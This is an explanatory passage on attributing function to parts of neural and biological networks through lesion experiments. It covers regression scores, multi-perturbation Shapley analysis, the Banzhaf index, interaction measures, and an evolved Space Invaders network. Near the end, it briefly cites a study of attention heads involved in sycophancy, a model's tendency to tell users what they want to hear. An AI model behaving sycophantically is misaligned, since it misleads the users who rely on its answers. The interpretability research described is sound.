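The weights w are the scores of the components. They apply to a single input, so an image classifier's components have different scores for each photograph. For an image classifier, the output is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit of any wrong label. Shah and colleagues set a few per cent of the components, chosen at random, to zero, recorded the output, and repeated this many thousands of times. They then used linear regression to find the scores that predicted the output with the smallest squared error.

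They tested the scores on new random ablations of the same size:

| Network and task | Components | Share ablated | Number of ablations | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, classifying small images | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, classifying photographs | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, predicting the next token of short stories | 64,512 | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
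| Phi-2, answering yes-or-no questions about a text | 55,552 | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

These correlations are far below those for the small evolved networks, which were 0.99 or higher. A correlation of 0.65 means that the scores account for only about 42 per cent of the variation in the output, but single-lesion scores for the same network had a correlation of 0.34 and so account for about 12 per cent.

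Too few ablations could explain some of the error, since ResNet-50 had only four or five for each unknown score. But when Shah and colleagues used a fifth as many ablations on the smaller ResNet-18, the correlation fell only from 0.7 to 0.65. Much of the remaining error in ResNet-18 probably comes from interactions between components, which a weighted sum can't express. Shah and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious why adding up separate effects works as well as it does in such nonlinear networks.

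They also used the scores to choose which components to remove. This is arguably a harder test, because a hand-picked set can behave quite differently from a random one. Removing eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent while preserving its overall accuracy. They also trained a ResNet-18 on images in which a blue square often accompanied aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images reduced the network's accuracy to 37 per cent, and removing 25 filters brought it back up to 84 per cent.

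In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to models that answer questions about images. They asked ten such models to name the main object in an image, to find out which attention heads carry information from the image to the text. They blocked a head by replacing what it reads from the image with an average from 100 other images.

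Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In 80 per cent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the ten models, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the effect on the correct answer's logit. Kim and colleagues therefore blocked a random 75 per cent of the heads, 10,000 times for each image, and fitted a weighted sum over the heads to predict the logit. The sum explained between 77 and 92 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model, in ablations not used for the fitting.

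To check the ranking, they blocked every head and then restored them one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. They needed fewer heads to recover 80 per cent of the effect than when they ranked heads by single ablations or by attention weight, which measures how strongly a head attends to the image. The attention weights did not correlate significantly with the scores. Attention weights are in effect recordings of activity, and have the same weakness as recordings from a brain.

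Kim and colleagues then blocked the highest-scoring heads in an otherwise intact model. They had to block many more heads to push the effect below 20 per cent than they had needed to restore it to 80 per cent. A small group of heads can produce most of the effect, but when those heads are blocked, others can still produce much of it. The gap between the two numbers of heads was wider in larger models, which suggests that these have more redundant heads.

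### How much to remove at once

Shah and colleagues removed at most a tenth of the components when they collected their data, while Kim and colleagues removed three quarters. This share affects the scores, because a component's score roughly measures what it adds when that share of the others is missing. If few are missing, a redundant component looks unimportant because its backups are mostly in place. Removing more components removes more of these backups, so the individual effects of the remaining components become visible.

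Kim and colleagues tried blocking from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent of the heads. Shares above 50 per cent all gave similarly good rankings, and better ones than lower shares did, meaning that fewer heads were enough to restore or remove most of the effect. This doesn't make heavy ablation better for every purpose, because a test that starts with every head blocked and restores a few also uses a heavily damaged model. In ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues found that scores based on removing 5 per cent of the filters were better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and scores based on removing 10 per cent were better for large ones. Light ablations are probably better for choosing a few components to delete from a working network, and heavy ones for finding a small group that can perform the task alone.

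Always removing the same number of components also means that the data determine only the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score and lowering the constant b to compensate changes no prediction, because the number of intact components is always the same. Something else in the fitting procedure therefore has to settle the overall level of the scores.

The choice of lesions can greatly affect the result, as the lamp example shows. If the data consist of the intact device and the three single lesions, linear regression gives the batteries 0 each and the lamp 1, just like single-lesion analysis. If they consist of all eight configurations, it gives the batteries 0.25 each and the lamp 0.75. These scores add up to 1.25, although the intact device's performance is only 1, and the formula predicts a performance of −0.25 when every part is missing. Shapley values always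 add up to the performance of the whole, because one of the axioms behind them requires it.

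## How does the Shapley value divide performance among the parts?

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among people whose contributions depend on who else takes part. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues recognised that lesion studies pose the same problem. In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* they treated a system's elements as the partners and its performance as the proceeds. They named the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA).

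Game theorists call such a venture a cooperative game. Kaufman and colleagues point out that multi-lesion experiments have essentially the same form, with the performance score as the worth v(S) of each coalition. The theory also assumes that the coalition with no members is worth 0. The players don't have to want anything or make choices, so they can be neurons or genes as well as people.

### Averaging over all orders

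Imagine that every element is disabled and a researcher restores them one at a time in random order. When element i's turn comes, some coalition S is already intact, and restoring i changes performance by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), its marginal contribution. The Shapley value φ of element i is the average of this change over all N! possible orders of the N elements:

φ_i = (1/N!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

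Here R runs through the orders, and S_R is the set of elements that come before i in R. The orders are only a way of weighting the results of lesion tests, so the method doesn't require rebuilding a brain neuron by neuron.

The lamp C and its two batteries, A and B, have six orders:

| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
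| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Single-lesion analysis gave the batteries 0 each and the lamp 1. It measures only what an element contributes when added last, with everything else already working. A battery added last makes no difference, but a battery added after the lamp and before the other battery does.

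Many orders put the same coalition before element i, so it saves work to group them. If S has s members, they can come first in s! different orders, and the N − s − 1 elements after i can follow in (N − s − 1)! orders. This gives a second form of the same formula, in which the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i:

φ_i = Σ_S [s! (N − s − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

For battery A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. A adds to performance only when it joins C alone, so its value is again 1/6.

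The weights follow a simple rule, which Ofir-Geva, Meilijson and colleagues explain in *Use of multi-perturbation Shapley analysis in lesion studies of functional networks*. One first averages an element's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the same size, then averages the results across sizes. Every size therefore counts equally, whether none, some or all of the other elements are intact. This takes far less calculation than averaging over every order of the elements, since thirteen elements have 8,192 coalitions but more than six billion orders. Averaging over orders is still useful for large networks, because researchers can estimate the average from a random sample of orders.

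### Four axioms

Shapley derived the formula from conditions, or axioms, that he thought any reasonable division should satisfy. Modern accounts usually list four axioms.

Efficiency means that the contributions of all the elements add up to the performance of the intact system. In a lesion study, researchers can therefore treat each contribution as a share of that performance. The name comes from economics, where a division is efficient if it distributes all the proceeds.

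Symmetry means that two elements receive the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. The two batteries must therefore receive the same value. The Performance Prediction Algorithm could give them different contributions even when it perfectly predicted performance after every lesion.

The null player axiom gives a value of 0 to any element that doesn't change performance, whichever other elements are intact. This condition is stricter than having no effect in a single lesion. Removing only battery A has no effect, but A isn't a null player because it lights the lamp when B is missing.

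Additivity requires that if the overall performance score is the sum of two others, an element's contribution to it is the sum of its contributions to those two. *Neuron Shapley* gives the example of several hospitals that use the same medical model but are not allowed to share their test data. Each hospital can calculate the neurons' contributions on its own patients, and researchers can then add up each neuron's contributions across hospitals. In the same way, a neuron's contribution to a network's average accuracy is the average of its contributions on the individual test images.

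The names can cause confusion, because Fakhar and Hilgetag use "additivity" for what game theorists call efficiency, the property that contributions add up to the performance of the whole. Shapley himself had only three axioms. The first, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, covers both efficiency and null players. If a group of elements determines performance whatever happens to the rest, the values within that group add up to the group's performance. Any element outside the group must then get 0, because adding it to the group leaves the performance, and so the sum of the values, unchanged.

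Researchers who don't know which parts matter can include irrelevant ones without changing the values of the others, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) proves. For example, a researcher who also lesions the lamp's paint will still get 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for the other parts. However, splitting a relevant part into several elements can change the results.

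### Why only one division satisfies them

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four axioms. The proof breaks a complicated system down into simple ones where the axioms allow only one division.

If a system scores 1 when all the elements of some group T are intact and 0 otherwise, elements outside T never affect the score, so they get 0. The elements of T are interchangeable, so they get equal values. These values must add up to 1, so each is 1 divided by the number of elements in T. If the system scores some other amount instead of 1, such as 5 or −2, the elements of T share that amount equally for the same reasons.

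Any table of lesion results is a sum of such simple systems, one for each group of elements. One finds the amounts by starting with single elements and working up: the amount for a group is its performance minus the amounts already assigned to all the smaller groups within it. For the lamp and batteries, only three amounts are not zero:

- A and C together: 1
- B and C together: 1
- A, B and C together: −1

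The last amount is negative because, with everything intact, the first two add up to 2 although performance is only 1. By additivity, an element's value in the whole system is the sum of its values in the simple ones. The lamp gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each battery gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The axioms fixed every step, so at most one division can satisfy them, and the average over orders does. It is efficient, for example, because the successive changes in every order add up to the total rise from zero to intact performance.

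*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value even when applied only to the game in question, its subgames, and the games obtained by adding and subtracting these. This largely answers the objection that a lesion study deals with one system, so it should not matter how the rule treats imaginary ones. In a lesion study, a subgame is the same system with some elements permanently disabled, so the argument stays close to things the researcher could test.

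In 1985 the economist Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value is also the only solution that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, without the null player and additivity axioms. Monotonicity means that if an element adds at least as much to every coalition in one system as it does in another, its value must be at least as high in the first. For instance, if further training makes a neuron more useful in every possible combination, its score should not fall. Ofir-Geva and colleagues consider Young's result a good reason to use the Shapley value to study brain damage. It's probably a better reason than the original axioms, because monotonicity is easier to defend than additivity for a measure of importance.

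These theorems show that anyone who wants contributions to add up to the whole, and accepts the other conditions, must use the Shapley formula. They don't show that a neuron "really" contributes a certain amount. The adding-up condition, called efficiency, is natural when people divide money, since all of it has to go somewhere. A researcher who only wants to know which lesions do the most harm may not need that condition.

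### What the number means

Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network averaged 337 points, and they interpret a Shapley value of 80 as meaning that an element contributes roughly a quarter of that performance. Removing the element wouldn't necessarily lower the score by 80 points, because the loss depends on what the remaining elements can do without it and could be anything from nothing to the entire score.

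The losses from single lesions can't be used as the parts' shares of performance, because they may not add up to the total. Suppose a system has a performance of 1 and fails completely if any one of its parts is missing. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, points out that every part then accounts for a loss of 1, although there is only 1 to divide. With ten parts, the losses add up to 10, while the Shapley value gives each part 1/10.

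When parts interact, their separately measured effects can add up to more or less than the network's output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses a small network whose output has the form w + x − yz. If the four signals are 5, 4, 2 and 3, the output is 3. Setting one signal at a time to zero gives effects of 5, 4, −6 and −6, which add up to −3 because the product is counted twice. Starting with all signals at zero and switching on one at a time gives 5, 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 9 because the product is never counted. The Shapley values are 5, 4, −3 and −3, which add up to the output of 3. In a network that only adds up its signals, all three methods agree, so single lesions would be enough.

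A negative Shapley value means that restoring the element lowers performance on average. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a negative value for the connection from input neuron −4 to output neuron 0. The program does nothing when neuron 0 wins the competition among the outputs. Neuron −4 excites neuron 0, and a connection from neuron 0 to itself inhibits it. In coalitions without this self-connection, the input from neuron −4 makes the network freeze and the score drops, so the input connection gets a negative value. But removing that connection from the intact network made no particular difference, because the self-connection was already suppressing neuron 0. Cutting the input connection would therefore help only if other damage had occurred first.

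Low positive values are also easy to misread. If the lamp had ten batteries instead of two, C's value would rise to 10/11 and each battery's would fall to 1/110. No single battery would look worth investigating, although the lamp needs at least one to light. A part's value can also change when another part is removed. If battery A is destroyed, B and C each get 1/2, so B's value triples even though B itself hasn't changed.

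Interpreting a Shapley value as a share of performance also requires accounting for the system's score when all its parts are disabled. An image classifier that chooses between two labels will be right half the time even if all its neurons are disabled. The Shapley values then add up to the intact performance minus this baseline, because they measure changes from the baseline. If the fully disabled game-playing network scored 148, like a program that picks random moves, the contributions would add up to 189 instead of 337, and a value of 80 would be 42 per cent of the total.

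A part's share of the performance also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a network scores 16 intact, 9 with only neuron X, and 0 with only neuron Y or with neither. The Shapley value of Y is (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5, or 22 per cent of the total. If the researcher uses the square roots of the scores instead, Y's share drops to 12.5 per cent, even though both scales rank every coalition in the same order. This problem arises with language models because researchers can measure the same answer by its logit or its probability.

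### The Banzhaf index

The best-known alternative comes from the study of voting. In 1965 John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by how often that vote would change the outcome, counting every combination of the other votes equally. Applied to lesions, the Banzhaf index is the plain average of an element's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the others:

β_i = (1/2^(N − 1)) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

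Battery A makes a difference to one of the four coalitions of B and C, so its index is 1/4, and B's is the same. The lamp makes a difference to three of the four coalitions of batteries, so its index is 3/4. Linear regression gave the same scores when fitted to all eight configurations, because fitting a weighted sum to every configuration, with equal weight on each, always produces the Banzhaf index.

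The index satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. Rescaling the numbers to add up to 1 makes the index lose additivity.

The Banzhaf index counts every coalition equally, so most of its weight falls on middle-sized coalitions, which are the most numerous. In a network of 19 neurons, each neuron has 18 others. About 90 per cent of the Banzhaf weight falls on coalitions in which between 6 and 12 of those 18 are intact, compared with 37 per cent of the Shapley weight. The coalition with all 18 intact, which single-lesion analysis tests, has a weight of 1/19 in the Shapley value and 1/262,144 in the Banzhaf index. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar contrast between the Shapley value and dropout, a training technique that switches off each input at random with a fixed probability. With many inputs, dropout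 nearly always leaves about the same share active.

Single-lesion scores, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley value differ only in how much of the rest of the system is assumed to be intact. Suppose each of the other elements is intact with probability q, independently of the rest. A battery makes a difference with probability q(1 − q), since the lamp must be intact and the other battery missing. The lamp makes a difference unless both batteries are missing, so it does so with probability 1 − (1 − q)².

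| Chance that each other element is intact | Each battery | Lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (single lesions) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 50% (Banzhaf index) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Average over all chances from 0 to 100% (Shapley value) | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |

The Shapley value averages over all levels of damage, so researchers don't have to choose how much to remove at once. This makes it a good summary when no level is of special interest.

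### What the method requires

To calculate exact Shapley values, a researcher needs a performance score for every coalition, and single and double lesions supply only a small fraction of these. With eight elements, such as the eight pairs of worm neurons, a researcher using only these lesions can measure an element's contribution when all the others, or all but one, are intact. These cases cover two of the eight possible coalition sizes, and so a quarter of the weight in each Shapley value. Kaufman and colleagues say the main constraint in biology is that experimenters can rarely disable many elements at once.

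Kaufman and colleagues argue that when a predictor supplies the missing scores, the resulting Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors tend to cancel out in the averaging. This holds if the predictor is unbiased, but averaging will not help if it consistently overestimates performance after heavy damage. According to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), the first versions of MSA were limited to systems with few elements because they needed a measured or predicted score for every combination.

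Half the weight of a Shapley value rests on coalitions in which at least half of the other elements are missing, and we can often learn little about normal function from these. *Neuron Shapley* reports that an image classifier's performance falls to almost nothing once enough of its filters are missing, after which adding one filter back rarely changes anything. Ofir-Geva and colleagues, who studied arm weakness after stroke, leave heavily damaged coalitions out of the calculation, partly because predicted scores for them add more noise than information. They also assume that patients with many damaged regions have a substantially different kind of impairment from patients with few. These are reasonable grounds for leaving such coalitions out, but the result is no longer the full Shapley value.

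The system must also stay the same between tests. The notation v(S) assumes that performance depends only on which elements are intact, not on when or in what order the others were lost. An animal that loses two regions a month apart may adapt to the first loss before the second, and so behave differently from an animal that loses both on the same day. The same coalition would then have two scores. Random variation is easier to deal with because scores can be averaged. Fakhar and Hilgetag had their network play the game 16 times for every lesion configuration and used the average.

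Finally, the experimenter must be able to lesion any combination of elements, including those rarely damaged together. The score can be almost anything measurable. In *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, it is the activity of one region in a simulated brain, and the players are all the other regions. Repeating the analysis for every region shows how strongly each region influences every other.

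A computer model meets these requirements much more easily than an animal does. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues demonstrated MSA on a model of the neural network that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on data from cats with temporarily cooled brain areas. In both cases, they found that MSA successfully quantified the contributions of the elements and the interactions between them.

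## How are interactions between parts measured?

An element's Shapley value is an average of its effects, so it can be zero either because the element never matters or because its good and bad effects cancel out. The effects cancel out for A and B, the mutually inhibiting pair. Performance is 1 when both are intact or both are missing and 0 when only one is intact, so each has a Shapley value of zero.

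If a researcher restores A first, performance falls from 1 to 0, a marginal contribution of −1. Restoring A after B raises performance from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. A's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, 0, and B's is the same. Removing either part from the intact system still abolishes the function, so a Shapley value of 0 does not show that a part is irrelevant.

### Pairs of parts

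For this reason, *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* introduced a measure of interaction along with MSA. As Kaufman and colleagues define it, the interaction between A and B is:

I(A, B) = φ(AB) − φ(A without B) − φ(B without A)

Here φ(AB) is the Shapley value of A and B joined into a single element, which an experimenter can only remove or restore as a whole. The other two terms are the Shapley values of A when B is permanently absent and of B when A is permanently absent. The result is positive if A and B contribute more together than the sum of what each contributes without the other, which is called synergy, and negative if they contribute less, which is called redundancy.

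| Pair | Value of the joined pair | Value of one without the other | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries A and B | 1/2 | A: 1/2, B: 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Battery A and lamp C | 1 | A: 0, C: 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Two parts that inhibit each other | 0 | A: −1, B: −1 | +2 |

The two batteries, joined together, share the credit equally with the lamp. Either battery alone would do the same, so having both adds nothing. Battery A and the lamp can produce light without battery B, so as a joined pair they have a value of 1. Battery A has a value of 0 without the lamp, and the lamp shares the credit with battery B when battery A is missing.

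The same number also tells us how much B changes the value of A. It equals A's Shapley value when B is always intact minus A's value when B is always missing. For the mutual inhibitors that is 1 − (−1) = 2. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes this relationship as one of the axioms that define the Shapley interaction index, a measure for groups of any size. For pairs, the index is identical to the interaction used in MSA. Both average the following difference over all coalitions S of the remaining elements, with each coalition size counting equally:

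v(S ∪ {A, B}) − v(S ∪ {A}) − v(S ∪ {B}) + v(S)

Unlike Shapley values, these interactions are not shares of performance. According to *Faith-Shap* (2022), the Shapley interaction index is the only one that satisfies a certain set of axioms, but those axioms don't include efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the full performance. In the lamp device, the Shapley values add up to the full performance of 1, and the three pair interactions add up to another 1/2.

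The word "synergy" can also mislead, because two parts can have a high interaction without achieving anything together. The mutual inhibitors have the highest interaction in the table because each cancels the harm that the other would do. Their joined value is 0, because the system works just as well with neither of them.

Whether two parts interact can depend on the scale of the performance score. Suppose the intact system scores 4, removing either of two parts halves the score to 2, and removing both reduces it to 1. The interaction is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the scores become 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A claim that two attention heads work in synergy is therefore incomplete without the scale of the score, such as probability or log probability.

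### Interactions of every order

Some interactions involve three or more parts. The proof that the Shapley value is unique has already provided a way to find them, because it broke the lamp device down into one amount for each group of parts: 1 for A and C, 1 for B and C, and −1 for all three. In general, the amount for a group T with t members is

m(T) = Σ_S (−1)^(t − s) v(S)

where the sum runs over every group S contained in T, including the empty group and T itself, and s is the size of S. Game theorists call these amounts dividends. Mathematicians call the complete list the Möbius transform of v, a name that *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) connects with a 1964 paper by Rota. The list loses no information, because adding up m(S) for every group S within T gives back the performance v(T).

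For the mutual inhibitors, the amounts are 1 for the empty group, −1 for A, −1 for B and +2 for the pair. Each part does harm by itself, and the pair's +2 offsets the harm from both. These amounts are also the coefficients in the formula 1 − a − b + 2ab, which reproduced all four test results, something the Performance Prediction Algorithm could not do.

Shapley values and pair interactions both summarize this list. An element's Shapley value is the sum of the amounts for all groups that contain it, each divided by the size of the group. The interaction between two elements is the sum of the amounts for all groups that contain both, each divided by the size of the group minus one. Battery A and the lamp get 1 from their own group and −1/2 from the group of three, so their interaction is +1/2.

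The full list is usually too long to read. Kaufman and colleagues therefore kept only the largest terms for their five yeast genes and arrived at this formula for DNA repair, in which a gene counts as 1 if intact and 0 if knocked out:

performance ≈ RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

Every term contains RAD18, so according to the formula the other genes have no effect without it. A high Shapley value for RAD18 could not have shown this. But shortening the list of terms removed the fifth gene, CTF18, whose contribution is spread over many small terms. Its Shapley value is about 4 per cent of the total. The formula also relies on predicted scores for the configurations that nobody tested.

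Most studies of artificial networks don't measure interactions, which amounts to assuming they are zero, as MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. They give the example of a program that recognises French. Replacing any one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly affects the program's output, so every word looks unimportant, even though replacing them all would change the output.

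MacLeod and colleagues split a network's behaviour into interactions of every order, much like the Möbius transform, but they replace inputs with random alternatives and average the results. When this takes too much computation, they suggest disabling a whole set of components together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of disabling each one alone. A difference means that some of the components interact, but doesn't show which ones. If there is no difference, the components may be independent, or their interactions may cancel out.

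### The network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag found a real example of such an interaction in their game-playing network. They produced the network by running an evolutionary algorithm 32 times and choosing the best result. The algorithm adds and removes neurons and connections as well as adjusting weights. A separately trained network compressed each frame of the game into six numbers, and the game-playing network received the numbers for two frames so that it could detect which way the shots were moving. It had 12 input neurons (labelled with negative numbers), one hidden neuron and six output neurons, each representing an action.

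The network averaged 337 points, more than twice the average for random play but far below the human average of 1,652. It scored 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise instead of the game, and 129 when they shuffled its weights, so it had learned to use its input from the game.

They began with single lesions and ran 512 trials for each. Among the neurons, lesions of inputs −1 and −9 did the most damage. Most others made little difference, and the network played better without neuron 4 or neuron −5. Among the connections, removing the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage.

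This is puzzling because lesioning neuron 0 cut all 11 of its connections, including the one to itself, but had almost no effect. The network's weights were fixed throughout, so it could not have adapted to the larger lesion.

The explanation lies in the conflict over neuron 0, the output for doing nothing, which input neuron −4 excites and the self-connection inhibits. If 1 stands for normal play and 0 for a network that freezes, the four cases are roughly these:

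| Connection from −4 to 0 | Connection from 0 to itself | What happens | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | neuron 0 is excited but holds itself back | 1 |
| intact | cut | neuron 0 wins and the network freezes | 0 |
| cut | intact | neuron 0 gets too little excitation to win | 1 |
| cut | cut | neuron 0 gets too little excitation to win | 1 |

Lesioning the whole neuron has the same effect as cutting both connections, so the network keeps playing. The table also shows that single lesions are misleading here, because they give the self-connection a score of 1 and the connection from −4 a score of 0, which suggests that the connection from −4 has nothing to do with the problem. The Shapley values are +1/2 for the self-connection and −1/2 for the connection from −4, and their interaction is +1.

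The measured values followed this pattern. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the elements, which required about 70,000 lesion configurations for neurons and connections together. The self-connection had the highest value, followed by the connection from input −1 to neuron 4, which represents one of the network's most frequent actions. The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value. Inputs −1 and −4 tend to be active at different times, so when −4 excites neuron 0, neuron 4 gets little support from −1, and neuron 0 can easily win unless it inhibits itself.

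MSA also ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-connection, but the mechanism in the table can't fully explain the ranking. When the elements are whole neurons, an intact neuron 0 always has its self-connection, so the harmful combination in the second row never occurs. Its high value must depend on how it affects play when other neurons are missing, but Fakhar and Hilgetag don't work out how.

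Fakhar and Hilgetag had to repeat MSA many times to measure pair interactions, since 51 connections form 1,275 pairs, so they used 100 random orders instead of 1,000. The self-connection and the connection from −4 had by far the strongest synergy. A few pairs were strongly redundant, and most interactions were tiny.

They then searched for paradoxical lesion effects like the one in Sprague's cats, where a connection had a negative value when another was missing and a positive value when the other was intact. They considered only pairs whose interaction was more than two standard deviations from the average, and found many paradoxical effects, mostly among synergistic pairs. The number is uncertain because the cut-off was arbitrary and the sample was small. The effect between the two connections to neuron 0 is much more certain, because the recorded activity of the neurons shows how it arises.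 It also proves that paradoxical effects do not require healing or relearning.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also checked the rankings against recordings. They measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the activities of all the neurons. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to reduce the score more, while the Shapley values showed no such relationship. This is only weak support for the single-lesion ranking, because the change in correlations and the drop in score are both measured in the same damaged network. A lesion that makes the network freeze will alter both its activity and its score, whatever the lesioned part does when other parts are missing.

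### The limits of a single signed score

Different mechanisms can produce the same pair interaction. Suppose batteries A and B are wired to a lamp that is always present, and either battery can light it without the other. Each battery alone scores 1 and both together score 1, so their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Now suppose that A is the only battery and B is a device that counteracts it by switching the lamp off. A alone scores 1 and every other combination scores 0, so the interaction is again 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1.

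Kaufman and colleagues found an interaction of the second kind in their worms. A pair of neurons called ASE helps the worm find attractive chemicals, while another pair, ASH, makes it less successful on average. For three of the four chemicals, the interaction was negative because each pair suppressed the other's contribution. It is plausible that the two pairs work against each other, since other experiments have linked ASH to the avoidance of toxic chemicals. Someone who knew only that the interaction was negative might have concluded that ASE and ASH were backups for each other.

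Averaging over coalitions can also hide interactions. Suppose a device works whenever at least two of its three parts are intact. If C is missing, the device needs both A and B, and the difference in performance that defines their interaction is +1. If C is intact, either one is enough, and the difference is −1. The average is 0 for every pair, although no two parts are independent.

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a system with three inputs, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. They treat the inputs as the elements and disable one by replacing it with a random value. Unless all three inputs are known, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its expected value is 1/2. The Möbius amounts for single inputs and pairs are therefore all 0. Only the group of three has an interaction,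 with an amount of +1/2 when the correct output is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0.

The Shapley interaction index assigns half of this amount to each pair, giving a score of +1/4 or −1/4. The same mechanism therefore looks like synergy for some inputs and redundancy for others. Other indices, including the one proposed in *Faith-Shap*, keep the orders separate and give each pair a score of 0. That score is correct for the pairs, but a researcher who looked only at pairs would miss the interaction.

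Aghilar and colleagues conclude that one signed score per pair cannot separate redundancy from synergy. They acknowledge that their theorem is narrower, because it covers particular indices on a particular system and does not prove that the problem arises in every system. Calculating interactions among three elements would also reveal what the pair scores miss here. But the device that needs any two of its three parts supports their broader point. A pair of its parts can be synergistic in one situation and redundant in another, and describing both takes at least two numbers.

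They propose three numbers for each element, based on how much adding it to a coalition reduces the system's error:

- Uniqueness is the smallest gain in any coalition.
- Redundancy is the gain when the element is added to the empty coalition, minus the smallest gain.
- Synergy is the largest gain in any coalition, minus the gain when the element is added to the empty coalition.

For the system with three inputs, this gives each input a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1/2, which is a fair description. But it fails on the lamp with two batteries, where it gives each battery a redundancy of 0 because a battery adds nothing to the empty coalition, which lacks the lamp.

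Their measure for pairs handles this case better. It records the largest positive and the largest negative difference across all coalitions, and gives the two batteries a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0. Aghilar and colleagues applied it to ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2, testing all 1,024 configurations on a task where the model had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Three of the heads copy names to the output, and their pairs had an average synergy of 0.27 and an average redundancy of 0.17. Whether these heads help or replace each other therefore seems to depend on which other heads are working. However, each pair's score comes from the most extreme of 256 coalitions, so a single unusual configuration can determine it.

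### Opposite meanings of redundancy

Many researchers use a quicker test and compare the loss from a joint lesion with the sum of the losses from single lesions. This is reasonable, but they disagree about what to call the results. The lamp shows which name fits:

| Parts removed | Loss from removing each alone | Loss from removing both | Joint loss compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries, either of which is enough | 0 and 0 | 1 | greater |
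| A lamp and its only battery | 1 and 1 | 1 | smaller |

Removing both redundant batteries causes a greater loss than the sum of their separate losses, while removing the lamp and its only battery, which cannot replace each other, causes a smaller loss than the sum. When researchers instead add parts to a disabled system, a smaller joint effect does indicate redundancy. With the lamp in place, each battery adds 1 by itself, and the two together still add only 1. This reversal between removing and adding parts probably explains some of the confusion.

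In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) uses the correct sign, counting a joint loss greater than the sum of the single losses as redundancy. He built networks of 24 components that included three redundant and three synergistic pairs, and gave a learning program the results of all the single lesions and some of the double ones. The program identified redundancy well but did not reliably identify synergy, so using the correct sign is not enough to recover every kind of interaction from a limited number of lesions.

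Several other recent studies use the opposite sign. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), ablating attention heads and MLP components together in a medical language model had 24 per cent less effect than the sum of their separate effects, which the paper calls redundancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating six heads together had far less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the paper concludes that the heads compensate for each other. But heads can't compensate for each other when all six are disabled. The result would make more sense if the heads were steps in the same process, or if ablating one or two of them had already done most of the possible damage.

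In information theory, synergy instead means information that several signals provide only in combination. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks attention heads by a measure of this kind. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced performance more than adding it to randomly chosen ones. This suggests that the measure identifies important heads, but not that those heads interact positively in the sense used in lesion studies.

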